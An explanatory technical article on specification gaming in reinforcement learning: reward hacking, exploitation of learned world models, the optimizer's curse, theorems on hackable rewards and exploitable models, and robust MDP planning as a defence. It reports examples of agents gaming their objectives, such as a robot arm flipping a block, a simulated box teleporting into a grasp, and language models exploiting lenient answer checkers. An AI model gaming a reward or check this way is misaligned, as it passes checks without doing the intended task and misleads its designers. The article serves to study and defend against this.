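# Planning against many plausible environments as a defence against specification gaming in reinforcement learning

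## Why optimising a single model finds its errors, and what planning against a set means

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns to choose actions that earn a high numerical reward. In practice, the agent has only an approximate model of how its environment responds to its actions, and its reward only approximately measures what its designers want. An agent that searches hard for the highest-scoring behaviour tends to find behaviour that scores well because of an error in one of these approximations. One proposed defence is to plan against many plausible versions of the environment and the reward at once, so that an error in any single version is not enough to make a plan score well overall.

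### The decision problem

Researchers usually write the agent's task as a Markov decision process (MDP). *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), a tutorial on learning from previously collected data, gives the standard form as (S, A, T, d₀, r, γ). S is the set of possible states of the world, and A is the set of actions open to the agent. T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and d₀ gives the probabilities of the starting states. The reward function r(s, a) assigns a number to each action in each state. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count.

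A policy π(a | s) gives the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. The return of one run is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, and the expected return J(π) is the average of this sum over all the runs that the policy could produce. The agent's aim is to find the policy with the highest J. (The "plans" in the examples below are policies under a plainer name.)

A reward t steps away counts only γᵗ as much as an immediate one, so the agent in effect looks about 1/(1−γ) steps ahead. This number is called the effective horizon. In *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, Sommer and Schilling (2026) set γ to 0.98 for robot tasks whose goal was 25 steps away and to 0.99 for goals 100 steps away, which gives effective horizons of 50 and 100. Errors add up over the horizon, so a reward function that overrates some behaviour by 0.1 at every step overrates its return by 0.1/(1−γ), which is 5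 for a horizon of 50 and 10 for a horizon of 100.

Later proofs rely on a second way to write the return. Let F(s, a) be the discounted number of times that a policy visits each state-action pair, called its occupancy measure. Then J(π) is the sum of r(s, a) × F(s, a) over all pairs. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), a theoretical paper on planning in inaccurate models, uses this form. This form separates errors in the reward, which change r(s, a), from errors in the dynamics, which change F(s, a).

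Agents rarely have the true T. They fit a transition model, often called a "world model", to recorded experience and then try out behaviour inside it, where a failed attempt has no real consequences. How far they can rely on the model depends on coverage, the extent to which the records include the states and actions that a new policy would visit. The true reward is usually unavailable too, so designers write a proxy reward or train one from human judgements, hoping it will rank behaviour as they would.

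### Two forms of specification gaming

In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define the term as behaviour that satisfies the literal objective without achieving the outcome its designers intended. They count both the reward and the choice of training environment as part of the task specification, so the term covers errors in either.

Reward hacking means exploiting the proxy reward. In one case that Krakovna and colleagues describe, designers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over, which raised its bottom face without stacking it on the blue block.

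Model exploitation is specification gaming that exploits the transition model. In *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL*, Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid robot to grasp a box by its handle and lift it, entirely inside a world model learned from 16.5 hours of recorded play. The policy learned to move the hand into a lifting pose, which made the simulated box teleport into its grasp. In another simulated run, the hand stayed at a distance and the box slid towards it.

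The Lego block did turn over, but the designers had rewarded the wrong thing. The reward for lifting the box was sensible, but the box never moved. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* still defines both forms in matching ways, as cases where the approximation and the truth rank a pair of policies in opposite orders.

Both problems still occur. Sommer and Schilling examined their planner's failures on a task where a robot arm moves a cube, and found that one of their world models predicted the cube would attach to the arm even when the grasp missed. They observe that a better search procedure cannot fix such a prediction. *HaWMPO* (2026), which trains robot policies inside a learned model of what the robot sees, treats the same problem as a cause of unstable training and gives less weight to the most heavily hallucinated segments of the model's imagined action sequences.

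The most direct remedy is to correct the model. Amigo and colleagues ran the exploiting policies on the real robot, recorded what happened, and retrained the model on the recordings. They did this seven times and collected 4.4 hours of extra data. Sommer and Schilling did much the same, and success on the cube task rose from 92.7% to 95.0% with one world model and from 85.3% to 93.3% with another. They report that exploitation decreased but did not disappear. This approach works where a failed attempt takes up only a few minutes of robot time, but the agent must act on its mistaken plan before the model can be corrected. Planning against a set of models might catch the mistake before the agent acts.

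### Why the best-looking plan is overrated

A search reliably finds a model's errors, even when most of the model's predictions are about right, because picking the option with the highest estimated value favours options whose value is overestimated. This effect is not specific to reinforcement learning. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) studied a decision maker who has noisy estimates of the value of several options and takes the one with the highest estimate. They showed that the chosen option will on average turn out worse than its estimate, even when every estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average. An option can have the highest estimate because it is good or because its error happened to be favourable, and usually both contribute.

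*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short version of the proof. Let i be the option with the highest estimate and k the option that is truly best. The estimate of i minus the true value of i is at least the estimate of i minus the true value of k, because no option has a higher true value than k. That second difference is at least the estimate of k minus the true value of k, because no option has a higher estimate than i. This last quantity averages zero because the estimate of k is unbiased. The average overestimate of the chosen option is therefore at least zero, and it is strictly positive whenever errors sometimes change the choice.

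The effect grows with the number of plans compared. Suppose that all plans have the same true value and that the estimates carry independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. According to Smith and Winkler's figures, which Ben-Haim reprints, the plan with the highest estimate is overrated on average by 0.85 when there are three plans and by 1.54 when there are ten. For a hundred plans, John D. Cook's *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (2026) gives 5.015 as the average distance between the highest and lowest errors. By symmetry, the highest error is on average half that distance above the mean, or about 2.51. Going from ten plans to a hundred therefore adds nearly a full standard deviation of error without finding a better plan, since all the plans are equally good.

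The chosen plan is overrated most when all the plans have equal true values, and less when their true values differ. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their article shows that the original figures understated this effect. With three options whose true values are −1, 0 and 1, the chosen one is overrated by 0.54 on average, not 0.22 as the article reported, although it is the best option 73% of the time. With true values of −2, 0 and 2, the average overrating is still 0.21.

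The same bias occurs in standard reinforcement learning algorithms. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, illustrates it with a tiny MDP. The agent can go right, which earns nothing and ends the episode, or go left into a state with many actions whose rewards are random, with a mean of −0.1 and a standard deviation of 1. Going left is a mistake, but an agent that has tried ten of those actions once each will have seen a best reward of about 1.44 on average, and if it uses that figure as its estimate of the value of going left, it goes left. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) relates this bias to overfitting, since a decision rule tuned on a sample looks better on that sample than on fresh data.

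Assuming independent errors of equal size is too optimistic for a learned transition model, because its errors are largest where the training data are sparse. Suppose that 90 of the hundred plans stay close to the recorded data and have errors of standard deviation 1, while the other ten lead into unfamiliar states and have errors of standard deviation 4. The plan the model rates highest will then usually be one of the ten, and it will be overrated by more than 6 on average. A search over policies therefore tends to favour those that visit states where the model is least reliable. *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) describes this in an agent trained inside a learned model of a video game, where policies that looked good in the model but failed in the game usually did so by visiting states far from the training data.

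Smith and Winkler also considered estimates whose errors rise and fall together. If two options are equally good and a common factor shifts both estimates by the same amount, picking the higher estimate does not favour overrated options, so the average overrating vanishes. Errors that all plans share are therefore fairly harmless to the choice between them, and the damage comes from errors that favour some plans over others.

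### What a second opinion can do

When a plan wins because one model's error favours it, using a second model can reduce the overrating. In the earlier example of ten equally good plans, the winner was overrated by 1.54 on average. If two models with independent errors estimate each plan, averaging their estimates reduces this to 1.09. Choosing the plan whose lower estimate is highest reduces it to about 0.67. With five models, choosing the plan whose lowest estimate is highest overcorrects, and the chosen plan looks worse than it is.

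This basic case for planning against many environments depends on the models making different errors. If both models make the same error about the same plan, a shared error, the second estimate adds nothing and the overrating remains 1.54 under either rule. Models that learn from the same records, with the same gaps in coverage, may well share errors. An ensemble, a group of models trained for the same prediction task, protects against overrating only to the extent that its members disagree where they are wrong.

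### Three ways to plan over a set

A planner's uncertainty set is the collection of transition models or rewards that it treats as possibly true. The planner can use any of several reasonable rules to choose a plan given this set, and different rules can lead to different plans.

Worst-case planning, also known as max-min or robust planning, picks the plan whose lowest return over the set is highest. A planner can instead use regret, the gap between a plan's return in an environment and the best return any plan could achieve there, and pick the plan whose largest regret over the set is smallest. (Ben-Haim uses "regret" for a different quantity, the gap between estimate and outcome.) Bayesian average planning assigns a probability to each environment in the set and picks the plan with the highest expected return.

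Suppose an agent is choosing among three plans using a set of two transition models, the learned one and a rival that fits the recorded data about as well. Plan A gives modest results under both models. Plan B is excellent if the learned model is right and nearly worthless if the rival is. Plan C lies in between.

| Plan | Return in learned model | Return in rival model | Lowest return | Largest regret | Average, 50% trust in learned model | Average, 90% trust in learned model |
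|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 10 | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 14 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 8 | 12.8 |
| C | 13 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 10.5 | 12.5 |

A planner that uses only the learned model picks B, which returns 14 in that model but only 2 if the rival is correct. Worst-case planning picks A, whose lowest return is 10, compared with 8 for C and 2 for B. Minimax regret picks C, because it minimises the largest shortfall from the best achievable return in each model. That best return is 14 in the learned model and 10 in the rival, so C falls short by 1 and 2 respectively, while A falls short by 4 in the learned model and B by 8 in the rival.

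The Bayesian average depends on the weights. With equal trust in the two models, C has the highest average. With 90% trust in the learned model, B again has the higher average, at 12.8 against 12.5 for C. B overtakes C when trust in the learned model passes 6/7, or about 86%. So a planner that averages over a set, but is confident in the wrong member of it, can make the same choice it would have made from that model alone.

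Smith and Winkler's remedy for the optimizer's curse is also Bayesian. They recommend treating each estimate as a noisy measurement, combining it with a prior judgement about how good such options usually are, and choosing the option with the best combined estimate. High estimates then shrink, and the unreliable ones shrink most. If the prior and the error distribution are right, the expected disappointment is zero. Ben-Haim objects that nobody explains where those distributions come from. The objection is fair, and it applies with more force to a learned world model, because nobody has measured its errors in unvisited states.

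Worst-case planning is appealing largely because it needs no probabilities. It also guarantees that, if the true environment is in the set, the real return will be at least the lowest return the planner computed. The drawback is a lower return if the learned model was right. In the table, A then returns 4 less than B and 3 less than C. This loss also grows with the set. If we add a third model in which A returns 1 and C still returns 8, worst-case planning switches to C, even if no one has good reason to believe in the third model. Choosing which models to include is therefore as much a part of the method as the rule for planning over them.

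Ben-Haim suggests a way to avoid fixing the size of the set in advance. The planner chooses a return that would be good enough and asks how far the estimates could be off before a plan misses it. For each plan, this margin is the estimated return minus the required return, divided by a measure of the estimate's uncertainty. If that measure is the gap between the plan's returns in the two models, a requirement of 11 favours C, whose margin is 2/5, compared with 3/12 for B. A cannot reach 11. A requirement of 9 favours A, which meets it in both models. Designers must still choose the required return, but they may find that easier than judging probabilities.

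### What would count as success

One measure of whether planning against a set of models reduces specification gaming is the gap between the return the planner predicted and the return the policy obtains. For model exploitation, this compares the return in the learned model with the return in the real environment. For reward hacking, it compares the proxy reward with the true reward, which researchers can compute only in test problems where they know the true reward and keep it from the agent. The gap can indicate gaming only when the predicted return is higher than the one obtained. A cautious planner that predicts a return of 8 and obtains 13 has been too pessimistic, but it has not gamed the specification.

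The other measurement is whether the real return is at least as high as that of a reference policy, meaning a trusted policy available before any optimisation. Ha and Schmidhuber's agent failed on both counts. In its learned model, at the least random setting, it survived 2,086 time steps on average, close to the maximum of 2,100. In the actual game it survived 193, while a policy of random moves survived 210.

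Neither measurement is enough alone. A policy that does almost nothing can be perfectly predictable and, on some tasks, appear competent. On Sommer and Schilling's cube task with a nearby goal, a robot arm that never moves succeeds 56% of the time, so a standard planner that scored 56.7% did barely better than not moving. A small gap between predicted and actual returns can also have causes unrelated to any set. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found only small gaps on a task of swinging up a two-link pendulum, over three training runs with ten test episodes each. It attributes them mainly to the short prediction horizon and partly to replanning at every step. An experiment has to compare the same planner with and without the set to show that the set helped.

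A high benchmark score is even weaker evidence. Sommer and Schilling compared six planners on the cube task, and the best, with a success rate of 92.7%, was the one that exploited missed grasps. They found the exploitation only by going through its failures.

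## Proofs about when a wrong model or reward can be exploited

When Sommer and Schilling retrained their world models on failed attempts, exploitation became rarer but did not stop. A mathematical reason to expect this is that an approximate reward or transition model almost always ranks some pair of policies in the wrong order, unless it ranks all policies correctly.

### Pairs in the wrong order

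Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two reward functions R₁ and R₂ hackable on a set of policies if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′),

where J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns under the two rewards. If the set contains no such pair, the rewards are unhackable, and switching to a policy with a higher proxy return can never lower the true return. This is a strict condition. Skalse and colleagues chose it because nobody can predict which policies a training run will pass through, so a guarantee has to cover every pair.

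Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each truly worth 1. If the designers reward only the attic, the proxy is hackable because cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although their true value is 2. If they reward the attic and the bedroom, the proxy ignores the kitchen but is unhackable, because it never ranks two sets of rooms in the opposite order to their true values. A small change in the true values can also make a proxy hackable. A proxy of 1 per room is unhackable when the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the proxy is hackable because it ranks the attic and bedroom together, truly worth 2.5, above the kitchen alone.

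Two kinds of proxy are safe for uninteresting reasons. A trivial reward gives every policy the same return, and an equivalent reward ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives the matching definition for transition models. With the reward held fixed, two transition models are exploitable if some policy has a higher return than another under one model and a lower return under the other. In the box-lifting case, one such pair would be the policy that made the simulated box teleport and any policy that lifts the real box but scores lower in the model. Only the order of the policies matters, so a model can get every return wrong and still be unexploitable. In one of the paper's examples, a model that mixes the true transition probabilities with 30% pure chance keeps the compared policies in the right order.

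### Why almost every approximation misranks something

The main theorem concerns value functions, which give the expected return of each policy. If two value functions are neither trivial nor equivalent, any policy set that contains an open subset also contains a pair of policies that the two functions rank in opposite orders. A subset is open if any sufficiently small change to the action probabilities of a policy in it gives another policy in it. Skalse and colleagues proved the theorem for rewards, and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends it to transition models.

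The result depends on the structure of decision problems and does not hold for functions in general. Skalse gives a counterexample in a summary post, *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*. The function tanh(x) always rises with x, while ReLU(x) is 0 for negative x and equals x otherwise. The two are not equivalent, because ReLU ranks all negative numbers equally and tanh does not, but they never rank two numbers in opposite orders. A designer might hope to write a simplified reward that relates to the true one in the same way.

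This fails for an agent that can flip a coin at the start of a run and then commit to one of two policies. Suppose two value functions never rank two policies in opposite orders. Then they share a best policy and a worst policy. If the agent plays the best one with probability λ and the worst one otherwise, its expected return rises steadily with λ under either function. Suppose another policy does as well as the mixture with λ = 0.3 under the first function and as well as the mixture with λ = 0.7 under the second. The mixture with λ = 0.5 then beats that policy under the first function and loses to it under the second, which contradicts the assumption. So every policy must match the same mixture under both functions, and the two functions rank all policies identically. The argument applies to both rewards and transition models.

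The cleaning robot shows the same effect. Rewarding the attic and bedroom was safe only while the robot had eight fixed options. If it can instead clean each room with some probability, always cleaning only the kitchen has a proxy return of 0 and a true return of 1, while cleaning only the attic 60% of the time has a return of 0.6 on both. The policy with the lower true return therefore gets the higher proxy return.

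Many agents use stationary policies, which choose each action from the current state alone, so they cannot flip a coin at the start and follow the result throughout. The proof for these policies uses gradients. The gradient of a value function at a policy is the change in action probabilities that raises the return fastest. For the robot, with the rooms in the order attic, bedroom, kitchen, the true gradient is (1, 1, 1) and the proxy gradient is (1, 1, 0). Cleaning the bedroom 5 percentage points less often and the kitchen 50 points more often raises the true return by 0.45 and lowers the proxy return by 0.05. Whenever two gradients point in different directions, some small step raises one return and lowers the other, so the policies before and after that step form a misranked pair.

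The remaining case is that the gradients point the same way throughout the open subset. In a finite MDP, the return solves a system of linear equations, so it is a ratio of two polynomials in the action probabilities. The behaviour of such a function on an open subset determines its behaviour everywhere. If the gradients are aligned on the subset, they are therefore aligned for every policy that gives all actions some probability, and one return is then an increasing function of the other. This makes the two value functions equivalent, which contradicts the starting assumption.

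Skalse and colleagues could use a simpler proof for rewards because the return is linear in the reward but not in the transition model.

The theorem also holds on the set of policies whose return is within any fixed margin of the best, so the misranked pairs are not confined to clumsy or erratic policies that no competent agent would use. Returns change smoothly with the action probabilities, so adding a little randomness to an optimal policy lowers its return only slightly, and the near-optimal policies therefore include an open subset. The theorem holds too for policies that are nearly deterministic, such as those that choose one action at least 90% of the time in every state. With the attic-and-bedroom proxy, a robot that always cleans those two rooms and never the kitchen gets the maximum proxy return of 2 and a true return of 2. A robot that always cleans the attic and kitchen, and cleans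 the bedroom 95% of the time, gets a proxy return of 1.95 and a true return of 2.95. Both policies are near-optimal for the proxy and nearly deterministic, but the proxy ranks the first higher even though its true return is 0.95 lower.

Skalse adds that the theorem covers policies close to a given base policy. Keeping an agent near a base policy therefore does not remove misranked pairs, though it can limit how much return the agent could lose.

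### Rewriting a model error as a reward error

Every case of model exploitation can be turned into a case of reward hacking. Suppose policy π does better than policy π′ in the real environment but worse in the learned model. Define a new reward R′(s, a) as the number of discounted visits that π′ makes to the pair (s, a) in the real environment, minus the number that π makes. Under R′, the real return of π′ exceeds that of π by the sum of the squares of these differences, which is positive. The original reward and R′ therefore rank the two policies in opposite orders, even though both rankings use the real dynamics.

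This construction has little direct use for planning. It starts from a pair of policies already known to be misranked, and R′ only has to reproduce that one reversal, so it may rank the other policies quite differently from the learned model. A designer therefore cannot protect against unknown errors in the dynamics just by adding a few such rewards to an uncertainty set.

The reverse translation, from a wrong reward to a wrong model, can fail. Suppose one reward function gives 1 whenever the agent takes action a₁, in any state, and another gives 1 whenever it takes a₂. Switching between them reverses the ranking of the policy that always takes a₁ and the policy that always takes a₂. Under either reward function, each policy's return is the same wherever its actions lead, so no error about the dynamics can reverse the ranking.

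### Restricting the agent to finitely many policies

The theorem needs an open subset, so one way to avoid it is to allow only a finite list of policies, such as the deterministic policies of a finite MDP. For rewards, this works in theory. Skalse and colleagues proved that, on a finite list, every true reward has an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it. Their proof gradually changes the true reward into its negative. Along the way, some pair of policies must swap order, and the pair is tied just before it swaps. The reward at the first tie has lost a distinction between policies but has not reversed the order of any pair.

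*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a condition missing from the original theorem, which is that the occupancy measures of the listed policies must not all lie on one line. If they do, a reward can only rank the policies in one order along the line, rank them in the opposite order, or tie them all, so no proxy can tie some and keep the rest in order. This minor correction excludes any list with just two distinct occupancy measures, since two points always lie on a line.

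Comparing two policies can still be useful. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves unhackability for the pair consisting of the reference policy and the policy that is optimal under the repaired reward. The proof relies on an earlier theorem in the paper, which states that the optimised policy has at least as high a true return as the reference. The result doesn't cover the policies in between, but whether the optimised policy will do worse than the reference is one of the things a designer most wants to know.

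Skalse doubts that the finite-list result will help much in practice, because the unhackable proxy it produces is essentially a slightly altered copy of the true reward. Designers who could write that proxy would already know nearly everything about what they want.

For transition models there is no corresponding guarantee, even with the corrected condition. The counterexample has two states and two actions, and the agent earns 1 each time it takes the correct action for its current state. One policy is always correct, one is always wrong, and one takes the same action everywhere, so it is correct in only one state. With γ = 0.9 and an equal chance of starting in either state, their respective returns are 10, 0 and between 0.5 and 9.5, whatever the dynamics. Every transition model therefore ranks the three policies in the same order, so no model can rank them differently and be unexploitable.

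The counterexample shows only that an interesting safe approximation does not always exist. The planner in it is still safe, since no wrong model could mislead it about these three policies. It remains an open question which finite lists of policies do allow an interesting safe approximation.

### How far ahead an inaccurate model can plan

A misranked pair may involve a trivial amount of return, so *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also has a graded definition. Two transition models are ε-exploitable if, for some pair of policies, one model puts π ahead of π′ by more than ε and the other puts π′ ahead of π by more than ε. With rewards between 0 and 1, this cannot happen as long as the effective horizon 1/(1−γ) is at most

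H(ε, δ) = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2.

The tolerance ε is in units of return, so ε = 1 equals the most an agent can earn in one step. The model error δ is the largest share of probability that the two models assign to different next states for any state-action pair, calculated as half the sum of the absolute differences between their next-state probabilities. H is called the safe horizon.

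With ε = 1, the formula reduces to 1 + 1/√δ. A model error of 0.01 allows an effective horizon of 11, and an error of 0.0001 allows 101. Making the model a hundred times more accurate extends the safe horizon only about ninefold. As a rougher rule of thumb, any horizon below √(ε/δ) is safe, which gives limits of 10 and 100 in these two cases.

The formula comes from a bound on how far a model can misjudge the return of a single policy. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, worked out the worst case. At each step, a fraction δ of the probability that the model had right goes astray, and from then on the agent earns nothing where the model predicted full reward, or the reverse. Writing h for the effective horizon, the error in the return is at most

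B = h − h/(1 + (h − 1)δ).

With h = 11 and δ = 0.01, B = 11 − 11/1.1 = 1. Suppose one policy's return were more than ε higher than another's under one model and more than ε lower under a second model. Then at least one of the two policies would have returns more than ε apart under the two models, which is impossible when B is at most ε.

The older form of this bound adds up the probability that the model newly misplaces at each step, with no cap on the total. With a horizon of 100 and an error of 0.1, it allows the return to be wrong by up to 990, although the largest possible return is 100. Lobel and Parr's version lowers that limit to about 91.

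A two-state example reaches the new bound exactly. One state gives a reward of 1 per step, and the other gives no reward and cannot be left. In one model, action 0 keeps the agent in the good state, while action 1 moves it to the bad state with probability 0.01. In the other model, the two actions' effects are swapped. At a horizon of 11, always taking the safe action returns 11 and always taking the risky one returns 10. The better action therefore differs between the models, with a margin of exactly 1 in each, and any longer horizon pushes the margin above 1.

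Being ε-unexploitable does not by itself limit the agent's loss to ε. The definition only counts cases where the gap between two policies is large under both models, so it misses a case where the learned model ranks a terrible policy slightly above a good one. But Lobel and Parr show that the policy that is optimal in the wrong model has a real return at most 2B below the best achievable, so its regret within the safe horizon is at most 2ε.

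These guarantees are hard to obtain for a learned model. For a tolerance of 1, a finite problem would need δ to be about 0.0004 at a horizon of 50 and 0.0001 at a horizon of 100, the two horizons Sommer and Schilling used. The error δ is also a maximum over every state and action, including those missing from the training data. If the model confidently predicts an impossible next state for even one state and action, δ is 1 and the safe horizon falls to 1 + ε, which is two steps at the same tolerance. Developers usually measure average prediction accuracy, which does not limit δ.

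But the bound can be very pessimistic about a particular model. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives figures for two exploitable pairs of models at γ = 0.9, where the largest possible return is 10. With a model error of 0.81, the largest ε at which the models were exploitable was 0.66, while the bound was 8.79. With an error of 0.64, the largest ε was 4.35, while the bound was 8.52. The less accurate model did less damage because the damage depends on where the errors fall as well as how large they are.

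Shortening the horizon was already a known remedy. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues showed in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* that when an agent estimates its model from data, planning over a shorter horizon can give a better policy than planning over the true one. However, a shorter horizon makes the agent neglect distant rewards. With an effective horizon of 11, a reward 50 steps away counts for less than 1% of an immediate one, compared with 61% at a horizon of 100. The safe horizon guarantees agreement only about returns computed with the shorter horizon, so it does not cover this loss.

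### From a misranked pair to a bad outcome

The theorem shows that a misranked pair exists, but training may not find it. Skalse and colleagues say that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Their definition is symmetric, so it also counts pairs in which some elaborate behaviour has a high true return and a low proxy return. For example, a robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to find a way to solve climate change, and failing to find one does no harm.

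Even the cleaning robot with the hackable attic-and-bedroom proxy can learn safely. Suppose it starts by cleaning each room half the time, for a true return of 1.5, and adjusts the three probabilities by following the proxy gradient. It ends up always cleaning the attic and bedroom and still cleaning the kitchen half the time, for a true return of 2.5. The proxy still misranks the same pairs of policies, but training never moves from the better policy in a pair to the worse one.

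Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, give an exact condition for training to pass through a misranked pair in one setting. They study language models that earn a reward of 1 when an automated checker accepts an answer. The checker accepts all correct answers and some wrong ones, and training follows the exact gradient in continuous time. Let p be the share of answers that the checker accepts and q the share of accepted answers that are wrong, so that p(1 − q) is the share that are correct. Reward goes up while correctness goes down between some two points in training if and only if, at some moment,

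p × (rate of change of q) > (1 − q) × (rate of change of p).

Suppose that acceptance rises from 60% to 70%. If the share of accepted answers that are wrong rises from 10% to 20%, correct answers still increase, from 54% to 56% of all answers. If that share rises from 10% to 30%, correct answers fall to 49%. Exploits can therefore make up a growing share of accepted answers while correct answers also increase, up to a point.

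Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often optimisation reaches a harmful pair in small simulated MDPs, including grids, trees and randomly generated environments. For each true reward, they built ten proxies by blending it in different proportions with another random reward, and optimised each proxy with increasing strength. In 19.3% of 30,400 cases, the true return rose and then fell. The drop was less severe in agents that looked less far ahead. By the theorem, any of these proxies that was neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward was hackable, so hackability alone is a poor predictor of harm. The 19.3% figure depends on how the experimenters generated the rewards, so it is not a general rate.

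The definition also ignores how much return is at stake and how likely the agent is to meet a given pair. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* suggests making it less absolute, for example by basing it on the correlation between returns. Its proofs, like those of Skalse and colleagues, cover only problems with finitely many states and actions.

These results all compare one value function with another, whereas a planner with an uncertainty set combines several. The theorem still applies when a planner averages over a set of rewards, because the average is itself a reward function, and it is hackable unless it is trivial or ranks policies in exactly the right order. Worst-case planning is different because the lowest return over a set, taken across all policies, does not usually match the return under any single member. It can still misrank policies. In the earlier example it ranks plan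 A above plan C, which is wrong if the learned model is right, though the mistake comes from too much caution rather than from gaming. Robust MDPs, the formal setting for worst-case planning over transition models, guarantee only a minimum return, and that guarantee can hold even when the planner misranks many pairs of policies.

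## Proofs about planning for the worst transition model

A robust MDP replaces the single transition model of an ordinary MDP with an uncertainty set U of models. Iyengar, and independently Nilim and El Ghaoui, worked out the standard theory in 2005. The planner looks for the policy π with the highest worst-case return

W(π) = min over T in U of J(π, T),

where J(π, T) is the expected return of π when transitions follow model T. Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, a survey of the field, present this as a game. The agent picks a policy, and an opponent then picks the model in U that gives this policy its lowest return. The opponent is only a way of computing W, and nothing in the real environment has to be hostile.

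### The guarantee

Suppose the true model T* is in U. Then W(π) is the minimum of a set of returns that includes the real return J(π, T*), so J(π, T*) ≥ W(π) for every policy π, including the one the planner chooses.

The optimizer's curse does not affect this bound, because a lower bound that holds for all policies at once also holds for whichever one the planner selects.

In practice the set of models is estimated from data, so it contains the true model only with some probability. The lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) leave as an exercise the proof that the guarantee holds with at least that probability. The probability must apply to the whole model. If a designer builds a separate 95% interval for each of 1,000 state-action pairs, about 50 of the intervals will exclude the true values. To contain the whole model 95% of the time, each interval needs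 a confidence level of about 99.995%, which makes it much wider.

A worst-case guarantee can be true but useless. In an example from *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Abate, Badings and colleagues, 2025), one action reaches a rewarding state with probability x and another reaches it with probability 2x, where x may be anything from 0 to 0.5. In the worst case x is 0, so every policy has a worst-case return of 0, and planning for the worst case doesn't favour the second action even though it is better for every other value of x. With x = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, always taking the second action returns 6.2, while always taking the first returns 4.5. Abate and colleagues suggest breaking such ties by ruling out any policy if another does at least as well under every model in the set and better under at least one. They prove that, for the sets they study, at least one worst-case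 optimal policy always remains.

### One step of the calculation

An ordinary planner works backwards. It computes V(s), the best expected return from state s, using the values of the states that could come next. The robust version of this rule, called the robust Bellman equation, is

V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ × min over p in U(s, a) of Σ p(s′) V(s′) ].

Here U(s, a) contains the next-state probabilities that the uncertainty set allows after action a in state s. Applying the rule once is called a backup.

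Suppose a risky action leads to a state worth 10 with an estimated probability of 0.9, and otherwise to a state worth 0. A safe action is worth 8. With no discounting or immediate rewards, an ordinary planner values the risky action at 9 and takes it. If the estimate could be wrong by up to 0.2, the robust planner assumes the worst case, in which the probability of the good outcome is 0.7. It then values the risky action at 7 and takes the safe one.

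The planner stops choosing the risky action when the possible shift exceeds 0.1. If more trials of that action had narrowed the shift to 0.03, the action would be worth 8.7 and the planner would still choose it. A robust planner therefore avoids risky actions only where there are too few data to support them, provided that the set of transition models is wider where there are fewer data.

The minimum is also easy to find with more outcomes. Suppose three next states are worth 0, 4 and 10, with estimated probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, each of which may be off by 0.1. The method that Suilen and colleagues describe starts each probability at its lower limit, giving 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, which leaves 0.3 to assign. It raises the worst state's probability to its upper limit of 0.3, then adds the remaining 0.1 to the next worst state's probability. The action is worth 5.2 in the worst case, compared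 with 6.2 under the estimates.

Repeating the backup for all states converges to the worst-case values, because each round multiplies the remaining error by at most γ. With γ = 0.9, 44 rounds reduce the error to less than 1% of its starting size.

### Which errors can occur together

In the equation above, the opponent chooses the next-state probabilities separately for each state and action. This requires the uncertainty set to have a property called rectangularity, which means that it contains every combination of the choices available in its separate parts.

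Suppose a robot can walk or run through rooms whose floors may be slippery. In a set that is rectangular by state-action pair, walking and running in each room are separate unknowns, so the set includes a model in which the kitchen floor is slippery for walking but not for running. In a set that is rectangular by state, each room has one level of slipperiness that affects both gaits, and this level can vary independently from room to room. In a set with shared factors, a few unknown distributions affect many rooms in known proportions. For example, the chance of a fall might be known for each room and gait, while where the robot ends up after a fall follows one unknown distribution throughout the building.

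The first two kinds make planning tractable because the opponent's choice in one state never limits its choice in another. A single model in the set is then the worst from every starting state, and the search over whole models splits into a small search for each state. *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets* (Li, Kuhn and Sutter, 2023) restates a result that Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem proved in 2013. For state-rectangular sets described by linear and convex quadratic constraints, a planner can approximate the best worst-case policy to any desired accuracy in polynomial time, meaning that computing time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

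The two kinds require different policies. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026) notes that when state-action pairs are independent, some optimal policy always takes the same action in the same state. If one unknown affects two actions in a state, choosing between them at random can be better. In an example from Suilen and colleagues, the value of the unknown that is worst for one action is best for the other. An agent that always takes the same action can be sure of only 55, while one that chooses by tossing a fair coin can be sure of 75.

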